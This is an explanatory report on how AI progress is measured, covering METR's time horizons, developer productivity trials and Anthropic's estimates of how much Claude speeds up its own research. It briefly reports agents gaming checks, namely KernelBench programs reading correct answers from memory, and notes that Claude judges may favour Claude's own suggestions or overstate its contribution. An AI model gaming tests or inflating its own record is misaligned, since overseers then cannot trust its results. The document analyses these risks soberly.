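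The strongest check of the 3.6-month figure would be to recalculate it with different lengths for the tasks that nobody has completed. Kinniment and colleagues include a section on robustness checks and an appendix on how they estimated difficulty. They also use a second measure of capability, called MCI.

#### What the work costs

An agent can also fail a task because it runs out of tokens, whatever its ability. METR therefore checks whether a model had enough tokens before publishing its horizon. This check matters more for longer tasks, which normally require more tokens.

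A time horizon doesn't account for cost. A person paid METR's minimum rate would cost $2,000 for a 40-hour task. If an agent needs $500 of computing for each attempt and succeeds half the time, each success costs $1,000 on average, plus the time someone spends identifying failed attempts. At $1,500 an attempt, each success would cost $3,000 on average, so hiring the person would be cheaper. Of two agents with the same time horizon, one could therefore be cheaper than a person and the other more expensive. In July 2026, Tom Cunningham of METR surveyed ways to compare agents as spending rises, according to METR.

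The choice of models also affects the trend. METR warns that its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models, because it has limited capacity and prioritizes models whose autonomy it needs to assess. It lists Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a horizon. A doubling time based on a few recent models can change noticeably when METR adds one it had skipped.

### Designing evaluations and scoring arguments

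A program can grade a week-long programming task if the goal is precise enough, but it can't judge whether a research idea is worth a month of work. Lee expects automatic grading to become harder as tasks get longer, because longer jobs tend to involve other people, changing goals and disagreement about whether the result is good. A suite limited to automatically graded tasks would represent real work less well as the tasks got longer.

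METR's update therefore includes tasks that need judgement, two of which Newsroom America describes. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Designing an evaluation is a good test of judgement, because a design can look convincing and still be useless. The designer has to choose an ability worth measuring, find tasks that require it, foresee solutions that the grader would wrongly reject, and prevent agents from passing without doing the work. People find this hard too. Although 93 developers helped with SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI announced a year and a half later that at least 16% of the benchmark's tasks were faulty.

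METR's researchers are well qualified to judge such designs because they build evaluations for a living. But they judge whether a design would be useful to METR, which depends partly on what METR already has, what it can afford and which questions it cares about this year. A model that doesn't know these things, like a talented new employee, may propose a sound design that METR doesn't need. Some of the models' failures may come from missing background, which a longer briefing could supply.

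Newsroom America's summary compares models with people on the philosophical arguments but not on the designs. It would help to know how METR's researchers would score people's designs under the same conditions, because most first proposals for an evaluation are probably not useful, whoever writes them. When METR asked maintainers to review patches, they accepted only 68% of those written by people, which considerably changed the interpretation of the agents' results.

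There is no answer key for the quality of a philosophical argument, so any standard for scoring it has to come from people's opinions in some form. A model falls short of that standard if it agrees with experts less than they agree with one another. But a model with better judgement than the experts would also fall short, because it would disagree with them too. Better judgement is unlikely to explain the present results, but the possibility limits what such a task could show about much stronger models.

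#### "Not one useful" and "borderline"

Reports of the evaluation-design results seem to contradict one another. Newsroom America writes that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on work requiring judgement. But Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", and METR itself describes the best designs as "borderline-useful".

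The most natural explanation is that METR's scale has a level between useless and useful. A design at that level might contain a good idea but need substantial work before anybody would run it. The best designs could then be called borderline even though none were definitely useful. Faisal's version is harder to defend, because a model that is borderline above the bar has still cleared it.

The count of zero useful designs doesn't show the improvement. A year earlier, the best models were "clearly below the bar", and the count would have been zero then too. Any measure that credits only finished, acceptable work stays at zero while the work improves towards the required standard, and may then rise quickly once many attempts reach it at about the same time.

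For METR's staff, zero is the figure that matters today, because they can't yet ask a model for an evaluation and use what it produces.

### Whether judgement improves more slowly

A popular explanation for these results is that models improve more slowly at tasks where feedback is slow or unclear. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This requires a quick and reliable way to recognize success. Mathematics and programming often provide one, but a choice of research direction may take months to prove right or wrong, and even then people may disagree about the reason.

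The explanation is plausible, and the results agree with part of it. Models that can do a week of programming are still only borderline at designing an evaluation. But this compares how good the models are now at each kind of work, while the explanation is about how fast they improve. A model could be far behind in one kind of work and still be catching up.

METR's results don't show how fast judgement is improving. On tasks with automatic grading, horizons double every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold in a year. On evaluation design, models went from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in about a year. Nobody can say which improvement is larger, because the difference between two verbal grades has no unit. Matt Putz of METR, one of Kinniment's co-authors, expects trends on tasks like evaluation design to remain hard to establish.

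The tasks are also a narrow basis for a general rule. Designing evaluations and scoring arguments differ from programming in the speed of feedback, but they also depend on background knowledge, taste and what particular people want, and any of these could explain why models do worse. To isolate the effect of feedback, METR would need to test several generations of models on many kinds of task that varied in how quickly they gave feedback but were otherwise about equally hard for people.

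Other evidence on the rate of improvement is mixed. Models improved about as fast on METR's messier tasks as on its tidier ones, though a program graded both kinds. But the share of SWE-bench patches that maintainers would merge may have risen more slowly than the share that passed the tests.

According to Newsroom America, OpenAI's models do worse on tasks that the company's employees assign than on those in METR's original suite, which are easier to do and to check. This is again a difference in level of performance, and a lower starting point evidently doesn't rule out fast progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that success on the company's internal research tasks rose considerably between March and October.

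Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed METR's move toward more creative tests and was not surprised that models did poorly on open-ended work. He thinks a fuller understanding will take much more research. There is reasonable evidence that models are worse at judgement than at checkable work, but it is still a guess that they are improving at it more slowly.

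## Whether AI makes experienced developers faster: METR's trials

In most benchmarks an agent works alone, and its score depends only on its output. When developers use an agent, they usually tell it what they want, read what it writes and correct it. How much time this saves, if any, depends on the developer as well as the agent, so METR ran experiments with developers doing their normal work.

### The trial of early 2025

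*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes METR's first trial, with 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects. On average, the projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for five years. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

Each developer listed bugs and features they wanted to work on anyway, splitting jobs of more than two hours into smaller ones. For each task, they forecast how long it would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. If they could, they were free to choose any AI tool or none. Otherwise, they could use a search engine but no generative AI. They usually recorded their screens while they worked. Another developer typically reviewed the result, as the projects normally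 require, and whoever did the task reported how long they had spent on it before and after the review.

One task was to fix a stdlib-js function that splits text into sentences. Given "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!", it counted each extra exclamation mark as a sentence. The developer expected the fix to take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The developer was randomly assigned to do this task without AI and finished it in 24 minutes.

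This design is stronger than most earlier research for two reasons. The developers defined every task before the coin flip, so AI couldn't raise the result merely by producing more code or more pull requests. The coin flip also prevented the developers from choosing to use AI only on the tasks that suited it.

The developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best tools of the time. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks where AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts. METR's estimate corrects for this.

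Almost everyone had expected the opposite.

| | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before each task | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. But they misjudged the effect of AI both before and after the study. This is a good reason to distrust people's estimates of how much time AI saves them, at least when nobody has checked those estimates against measured times.

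The size of the slowdown is uncertain because the trial had only 16 developers, and at the lower end of the confidence interval it would hardly matter. But the whole interval is far from the 24% time saving the developers had forecast.

### Where the time went

METR's staff labelled what the developers were doing in usable screen recordings of 74 tasks. With AI allowed, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output, 4% waiting for it, and some writing prompts. They were also idle for a somewhat larger share of the time.

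The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and they still spent time requesting and reading the ones they rejected. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI before deleting everything and writing the solution himself. Three quarters said they read every line the AI wrote, and 56% often had to make major changes.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they kept using it when it slowed them down. They knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to contribute. The projects were large and complex, the AI's output was unreliable, and the AI lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. For example, a maintainer may know that a strange-looking line of code has to stay because some old data depends on it.

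The slowdown was greater on the kinds of tasks the developers already knew well. One developer who had never used Git hooks, small programs that run automatically when someone saves changes to a project, thought AI had saved him three hours. Another said an agent could not do better than the dedicated maintainer of a very specialised part of the code.

The evidence was against six of the causes, including unfamiliar editing software and cheating. METR found only three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 recordings. The evidence on the other ten causes was unclear. For instance, the developers may have needed more practice, but they showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. They may also have done more than the tasks required, since they wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when AI was allowed. But those who said their tasks had grown in this way were slowed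 down less than the others. METR warns that the trial was too small to draw firm conclusions about any single cause.

These causes help explain how a model can do well on a benchmark and still save its user little time. In its August 2025 study, METR gave an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet tasks from two of the trial's projects. The agent passed the tests about as often as expected from its time horizon, so the tasks weren't unusually hard for it. But none of the patches METR reviewed was ready to merge, and METR estimated that they needed an average of 42 minutes of repair, on tasks that had taken maintainers an average of 78 minutes.

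This leaves 36 minutes to explain the task, wait for the agent, read the patch and find what is wrong with it. If those steps take longer, doing the task by hand is quicker. METR's reviewers could also compare patches with the maintainers' solutions, so a developer without such a solution might take longer to repair a patch. Benchmark scores don't include any of this time, because the instructions are already written and nobody has to use the patch afterwards.

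How well the developer knows the code matters just as much. One repair in METR's own repository took a maintainer 5 minutes and a hired tester 81. If supervising an agent takes 15 minutes, using one would save the tester over an hour but slow the maintainer down by ten minutes. METR bases its time horizons on people who are new to the code, whereas the developers in the trial had known theirs for years.

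### The second trial

METR began another trial in August 2025, as more developers were adopting agents such as Claude Code and Codex (METR, 2026). It recruited 57 developers, ten from the first trial and 47 new ones, and collected data on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. Some of the new projects were smaller and less mature. METR also cut the developers' pay to $50 an hour.

The ten returning developers took an estimated 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

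The change from 19% more time to 18% less is harder to attribute to chance, because it is a little over twice its standard error, assuming the two studies are independent. It could still partly reflect which six developers stayed away and which tasks the others chose.

Developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks, chosen by coin flip, without it. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours by hand.

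Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would cut the time by 10% on six of them and by 60% on the other four. If the developer submits only the first six, the trial measures a saving of 10%, although the average saving over all ten is 30%. The researchers can't correct for this afterwards, because they have no times for the tasks that developers didn't submit.

METR therefore thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates. Two other problems may also have lowered the estimates. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the unfinished tasks were the slow ones, work without AI looks faster than it was. Developers who ran an agent on one task while working on another also found it hard to say how long each had taken, and any time they counted twice would make AI look slower. The lower pay probably made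 people choosier too, so enthusiasm for AI may not explain all the refusals.

The size of the bias depends on whether developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up, and the first trial gives reason to doubt that they can. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the data to test how much the selection could have lowered the measured speed-up. It put the overall speed-up at 6%, with estimates between 5% and 25% for different tasks and developers. Even under assumptions chosen to favour a large effect, giving more weight to underrepresented kinds of tasks and developers raised the overall figure to 20%. Reweighting cannot show how AI affects kinds of task that nobody submitted.

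METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that recent models do speed developers up materially, but called the organisation's trial method "now unreliable". METR has listed several replacements, each with a weakness. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to accept random assignment, but would cost more per hour. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would give them little reason to hold back individual tasks, but more people would refuse to take part and the results would be less precise. Setting everyone the same tasks would mean that developers no longer worked on code they know, and their familiarity with the code seems to have been a main cause of the original slowdown.

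### Surveys and transcripts

METR's research notes up to late November 2026 include no newer trial. METR has turned to methods that don't require anyone to give up AI.

In May 2026, METR (2026) published a survey that asked people how much AI had changed the value of their work. On average, respondents estimated that their work was 1.3 times as valuable as it would have been without AI in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected it to be 2.5 times as valuable in March 2027. METR was measuring a slowdown around the time of the first estimate, though the survey had different respondents and asked about value instead of speed. METR's staff gave lower estimates than any other group it studied, possibly because they remembered the trial. METR sees tentative reasons to think the estimates are too high.

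METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) is based on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of METR's technical staff in January 2026. For each person and day, METR divided the time the work would have taken without AI by the time it took with AI. The results for the seven people ranged from about 1.5 to 13.

METR estimated the time spent with AI by counting the ten-minute periods in which the person typed at least one message. This estimate can be too high, because one short message counts as ten minutes, or too low, because half an hour of reading code without typing counts as nothing. To estimate the time without AI, METR had GPT-5 estimate from a shortened transcript how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the parts that succeeded. METR compared 34 of these estimates with people's own, and they were typically within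 a factor of two or three, with GPT-5's usually longer.

Several of the staff estimated how much faster Claude Code had made them, and all their estimates were below the calculated figures. Since the developers in the 2025 trial had overestimated their speed-up, this suggests that the calculated figures are too high.

Even a correct figure could greatly exceed the gain in finished work, because AI changes what people choose to do. If someone spends 20 minutes with an agent on a small convenience tool that would have taken four hours by hand, the calculated speedup is a factor of 12, but without AI that person wouldn't have spent four hours on it. One staff member judged that three and a half of eight pull requests, which made up almost half of the estimated time, were work of this kind. Epoch AI warns that its own estimates for the engineers who develop Codex have the same problem, because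 without AI they would have built less, or built it differently.

The transcripts also leave out everything people do without Claude Code. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours a day coding, at four times the normal speed, and four hours in meetings. The researcher does 16 hours' worth of coding and four of meetings, which is 2.5 times the usual amount of work if the extra coding is as useful as the rest. But if each hour's worth of coding requires an hour of meetings, the work that used to fill an eight-hour day now takes five hours, and the gain is only 1.6 times.

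METR regards its figures as a soft upper limit on the true gain. The person with the highest factor kept more than two agents running at once on average, while the other six mostly ran one at a time. METR's first trial timed issues one by one, so it may have missed some of the time people can save by running several agents at once. But work that gets done only because an agent is available may also be worth less.

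### A company that set out to double its output

Researchers can also study developers who already use AI at work. These studies can cover many more people than a trial, but the developers decide when to start using it, so it's harder to find a fair comparison.

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

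Some of this increase may have had other causes, such as pressure to reach the target. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after they first used AI, and adjusted for the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. For example, if a developer's output rises by 30% while those coworkers' output rises by 10%, the estimated effect is an increase of about 18% (1.30 / 1.10 ≈ 1.18).

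By this method, output rose by about 12% when a developer began using AI and kept growing with further use, reaching 1.46 times the earlier level by April 2026. The rest of the doubling came from changes that affected everyone in the same months. Better models may have contributed to those changes, but people were also using AI more as each new model appeared, so the researchers couldn't separate the two effects.

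Most of the 1.46 depends on the link between accumulated use and output, which is the least certain part of the estimate. Developers who produce more code also accumulate more AI-written code, so high output may cause heavy use as well as result from it. The evidence that adopting AI raises output is much stronger than the evidence for how much it does. Other statistical methods put the average effect between 14% and 42%, and one estimate of about 18% could have been chance.

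People who know their employer is counting pull requests can also split their work into smaller ones. He and his colleagues found little sign of this, as the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days also explain at most a fifth of the gain. Larger pull requests aren't necessarily more valuable, though, and the data don't measure what the added code achieved.

The effect was 44% in repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, though the smaller figure could be due to chance. The trial found a slowdown in large, mature projects, which fits this pattern, so the two studies conflict less than their headline figures suggest.

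Reviewing didn't speed up in the same way, and part of the gain came from people checking less. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from 19% to 84%.

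This saving would not be real if more faults got through. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, which suggests that obvious faults did not increase, but some bugs take months to appear. Spending on Claude Code grew from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The company put no limit on its developers' use of AI, and He et al. consider their results closer to an upper bound than to what a typical company could expect.

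### From written code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. Their figures add up the effects of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own.

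| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

The best-known comparison is between the 180% rise in commits and the 30% rise in releases, but the two figures don't cover the same tools. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* explains that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for agents that work on their own, because such agents can't release software directly. Without those agents, commits rose by 140%, which is the fairer figure to compare with the 30%. The gap is still very large, though some of it may be because releases contain more than they used to, which a simple count would miss.

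Demirer and colleagues have good evidence that the rise in activity is linked to AI. Adopters and their matches had followed similar trends beforehand, and the researchers checked their method by applying it to coding tools without AI. But someone may start a new project and install an agent in the same week, and matching people on their earlier activity can't separate the effects of the two. The study by He and colleagues has the same problem, though it can compare people who work for the same employer in the same month. METR's trials randomly assigned who used AI on which task, so a developer's plan to start a new project couldn't bias the comparison.

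Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing and testing. In their model, having more code is of little use unless people also do more of that work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that code and human effort are poor replacements for each other. If both have equal weight (a simplification), the output of one stage is

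$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where X is the amount of code coming in and H is the human effort. The exponent follows from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. With X and H both equal to 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. An unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%, because people would still have the same time to deal with it. The limit would move if AI took over the reviewing and testing as well.

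Demirer and colleagues also looked at the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores and at SourceForge, a site for downloading software. The number of new applications has risen since mid-2025 in all of them except SourceForge, where it changed little. But total use of new applications in their first three months hasn't increased in any of the four, and a growing share of new applications have almost no users. The researchers can't tell whether these applications are poor or people haven't found them yet.

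## How Anthropic measures Claude's share of its own research

Anthropic also tracks how much of its own work Claude does. The company wants to know how close it is to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its successor without human help. Anthropic published many of its figures in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026, days after filing to go public. Tom's Hardware points out that the figures are self-reported and unaudited.

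### The share of merged code

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. People wrote less than a fifth of the merged code, because the remainder includes code generated by other programs and lines by Claude that the attribution software missed. Anthropic's leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code.

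The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If people had written a fifth of that code, the typical engineer would have written 1.6 times as much by hand as in 2024 (0.2 × 8), which is hard to believe. Claude's true share is therefore probably well above 80%.

Claude's share of the lines of code can be higher than its share of the research. Claude may write 200 lines where an engineer would have written 50, and a line count doesn't measure the work of deciding what to build. Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Demirer and colleagues found that lines of code rose far more than releases among the GitHub developers they studied.

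Anthropic also has a Claude model judge whether Claude Code sessions succeeded. A session counts as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic warns that changes in what people ask for can move the success rate in the short term. The rate could also rise if users check the work less carefully and so correct it less often.

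### Speeding up a training program

Anthropic gives every new model the same piece of code, which trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The result must still pass a fixed set of correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

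The score is based on measured time and test results, so it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The main risk is that code will pass the tests without doing the full job, as happened with KernelBench when agents' programs could read the correct answers from memory.

The size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was. If one wasteful step takes 98 of every 100 seconds, removing it makes the program 50 times as fast, but the same skill applied to well-tuned code might save only a few seconds. Anthropic therefore warns against reading the 52 as a speed-up of its real training. The comparison between models is sound because they all started from the same code, but comparing them with people is weaker because Anthropic doesn't estimate how far a researcher would get in a week.

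### Choosing what to try next

In the training-code task, someone else sets the goal. To test Claude's judgement, Anthropic looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, chose between each model's suggestion and the researcher's. This judge chose Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

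The researcher is known to have chosen badly at these moments. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If both rates apply to Mythos Preview, the judge would prefer its suggestions more than half the time overall only if researchers chose badly more than about two thirds of the time. A Claude judge may also favour suggestions that resemble its own. The improvement from one model to the next is more informative than the 64%, and Anthropic calls the result an early signal.

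Anthropic has also let Claude agents run a whole research project, on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Each team was scored on the share of a performance gap it closed. Two researchers closed about 23% in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, which made it well suited to agents that can test many ideas against a score. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

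### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, which grades the company's AI research by how much of the work Claude takes on. At the level Anthropic calls AL4, Claude leads the work and people supervise it. The share of work at this level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

Anthropic discloses that it used its own models to make the ratings. The models can apply one standard to far more work than people could read, but they may overstate Claude's contribution. They may also count Claude as leading a project when it only wrote most of it. Researchers could measure these errors by rating a sample of the same work without seeing the models' ratings.

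The share can also rise without Claude replacing anyone. Suppose, for simplicity, that the index counted projects, and that people at a company lead 99 projects and Claude leads one. Six months later, people still lead 99, but Claude leads 35 small ones that nobody would have bothered with before. Claude's share has risen from 1% to 26% (35 of 134). Some of Claude's work at Anthropic is like this. In April 2026, it shipped over 800 fixes for a class of software errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

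In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and that research may be close to fully automated by the end of that year. The two published shares can't support such precise dates. A straight line through them passes 50% in about February 2027, while an S-shaped curve, which starts slowly and then steepens, passes it before the end of 2026. Neither projection accounts for the possibility that the remaining work is harder to hand over to Claude.

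### How long Claude Code runs without interruption

In early 2026 Anthropic also published a study of how long Claude Code works before it stops or the user interrupts it. The median stretch lasted about 45 seconds. The longest stretches, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and January 2026.

Anthropic timed the agent, so these figures can't be compared with METR's time horizons, which are in human working time. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the faulty setting in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two to three days. Measured by running time, the task counts as about two hours, and it would count as less if a faster model had done the same work.

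Running time also depends on the user, who may stop a capable agent every minute to approve each step or trust it to run for an hour. A long run can also end in failure. The study is therefore evidence of how much freedom people give Claude Code, and only indirect evidence of what it can do.

### Anthropic's capability index

Anthropic uses a capability index to measure whether the models themselves are improving faster, which none of these measures shows. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. It estimates the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulty together, much as Nguyen and Fithian did with METR's tasks, so new benchmarks can replace saturated ones. Epoch AI publishes an index of this kind, the ECI. Anthropic's version, the AECI, includes models the company hasn't released.

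The two indexes can disagree. Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the AECI gives more weight to coding and other agentic tasks, while progress in mathematics matters more to the upper end of Epoch AI's index. An index weighted toward coding would rise faster if Anthropic concentrated its training on coding.

Acceleration is the index's yearly growth after a given date divided by its yearly growth before that date. Using eight of its models up to Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic estimated the earlier growth at about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview then scored about 5.8 points above the level this trend predicted, which put it about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only about one point above the trend. At that point, the evidence of acceleration came largely from Mythos Preview.

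### A threshold at twice the pace

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for research automation, which is reached when AI doubles the company's pace of progress. Beyond that threshold, dangerous abilities could arrive before the company can prepare for them.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Benzinga (2026), it was less confident of this than before because its most concrete task-based tests were becoming saturated.

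A private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR read the private version and calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR told Anthropic that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

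METR also published a formal assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

According to thezvi, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September. In the card for Haiku 5.5, the figure was about 1.7. Both figures are below two, but "at least 1.5" does not rule out a speed-up of two or more.

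### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated and how much of the acceleration was due to AI. They published their findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff. It also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, and records of the computing power used for training, algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code output and spending on agents. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its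 computing power between safety and capabilities.

METR found that Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani quote METR as saying that Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

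METR judges overall, partly from evidence it couldn't publish, that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions that the team did not fully agree.

#### How firm the 1.9 is

The 95% interval covers chance variation under one method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understate how fast it was improving, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. In the first case, if Anthropic's earlier growth was about a third faster than measured, its recent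 growth is 1.4 times the old rate, not 1.9.

Much of the evidence also comes from models that outsiders can't test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Adding new unreleased models raised the estimate from 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card to 1.9, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Thezvi concedes that with the public models alone, one can argue that Mythos Preview was a one-off jump and the rate of progress hasn't otherwise changed.

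A ratio of slopes also assumes that a point at the top of the index represents as much progress as a point lower down. METR says Anthropic's benchmarks are saturating, which makes this harder to verify. The index covers tasks that a program or a model can grade, and METR doesn't claim that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast at messier work.

#### Staff who feel twelve times as productive

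Anthropic's employees report gains much larger than a factor of two. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. By October, users of the best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, according to informal Slack polls. That was roughly double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

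METR regards the Slack polls as very weak evidence because people answered them with little thought. METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's surveys in May, recommending larger samples, different framing and finer response options. In METR's first trial, developers believed that AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considers even the fourfold claim very unlikely if taken literally. According to its *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the claim would mean that Anthropic gains as much from AI as it would if its technical staff did four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking.

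But the company's gain can be far smaller than its staff's, as in METR's example of the researcher who spends half the day in meetings. If AI makes a fraction f of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/12}$$

With f at 55%, S is about 2. Anthropic cites this rule, Amdahl's law, and says human code review has become a bottleneck at the company.

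### Whether AI caused the acceleration

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and stresses how uncertain this is. It is confident that training compute doesn't explain why scores started growing faster, because compute growth did not speed up. The interviews and surveys are consistent with a doubling caused by AI, and METR believes that AI's contribution has grown over the year.

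This public evidence is not enough to establish the cause. Progress on benchmarks has sped up by a similar amount before, when AI did very little research. The best score on Epoch AI's index began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, when Claude wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's merged code. Epoch AI links that change to more reinforcement learning and to the arrival of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. A new training method can therefore nearly double the rate of progress without AI doing the research. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025.

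The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano point to spending and other inputs. METR's finding on training compute answers only part of this objection, because a company can also hire more researchers, buy more data, run more experiments or use the same amount of training compute better. METR saw figures on headcount and much else, so it may have good grounds for discounting these inputs, but readers can't check them.

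The two explanations also overlap, because a company that spends more on running agents is also using more AI. To assess recursive self-improvement, researchers need to know whether the same money would have produced as much progress without agents. Comparing teams that adopted agents at different times would help to answer that, as would giving randomly chosen projects less access to them.

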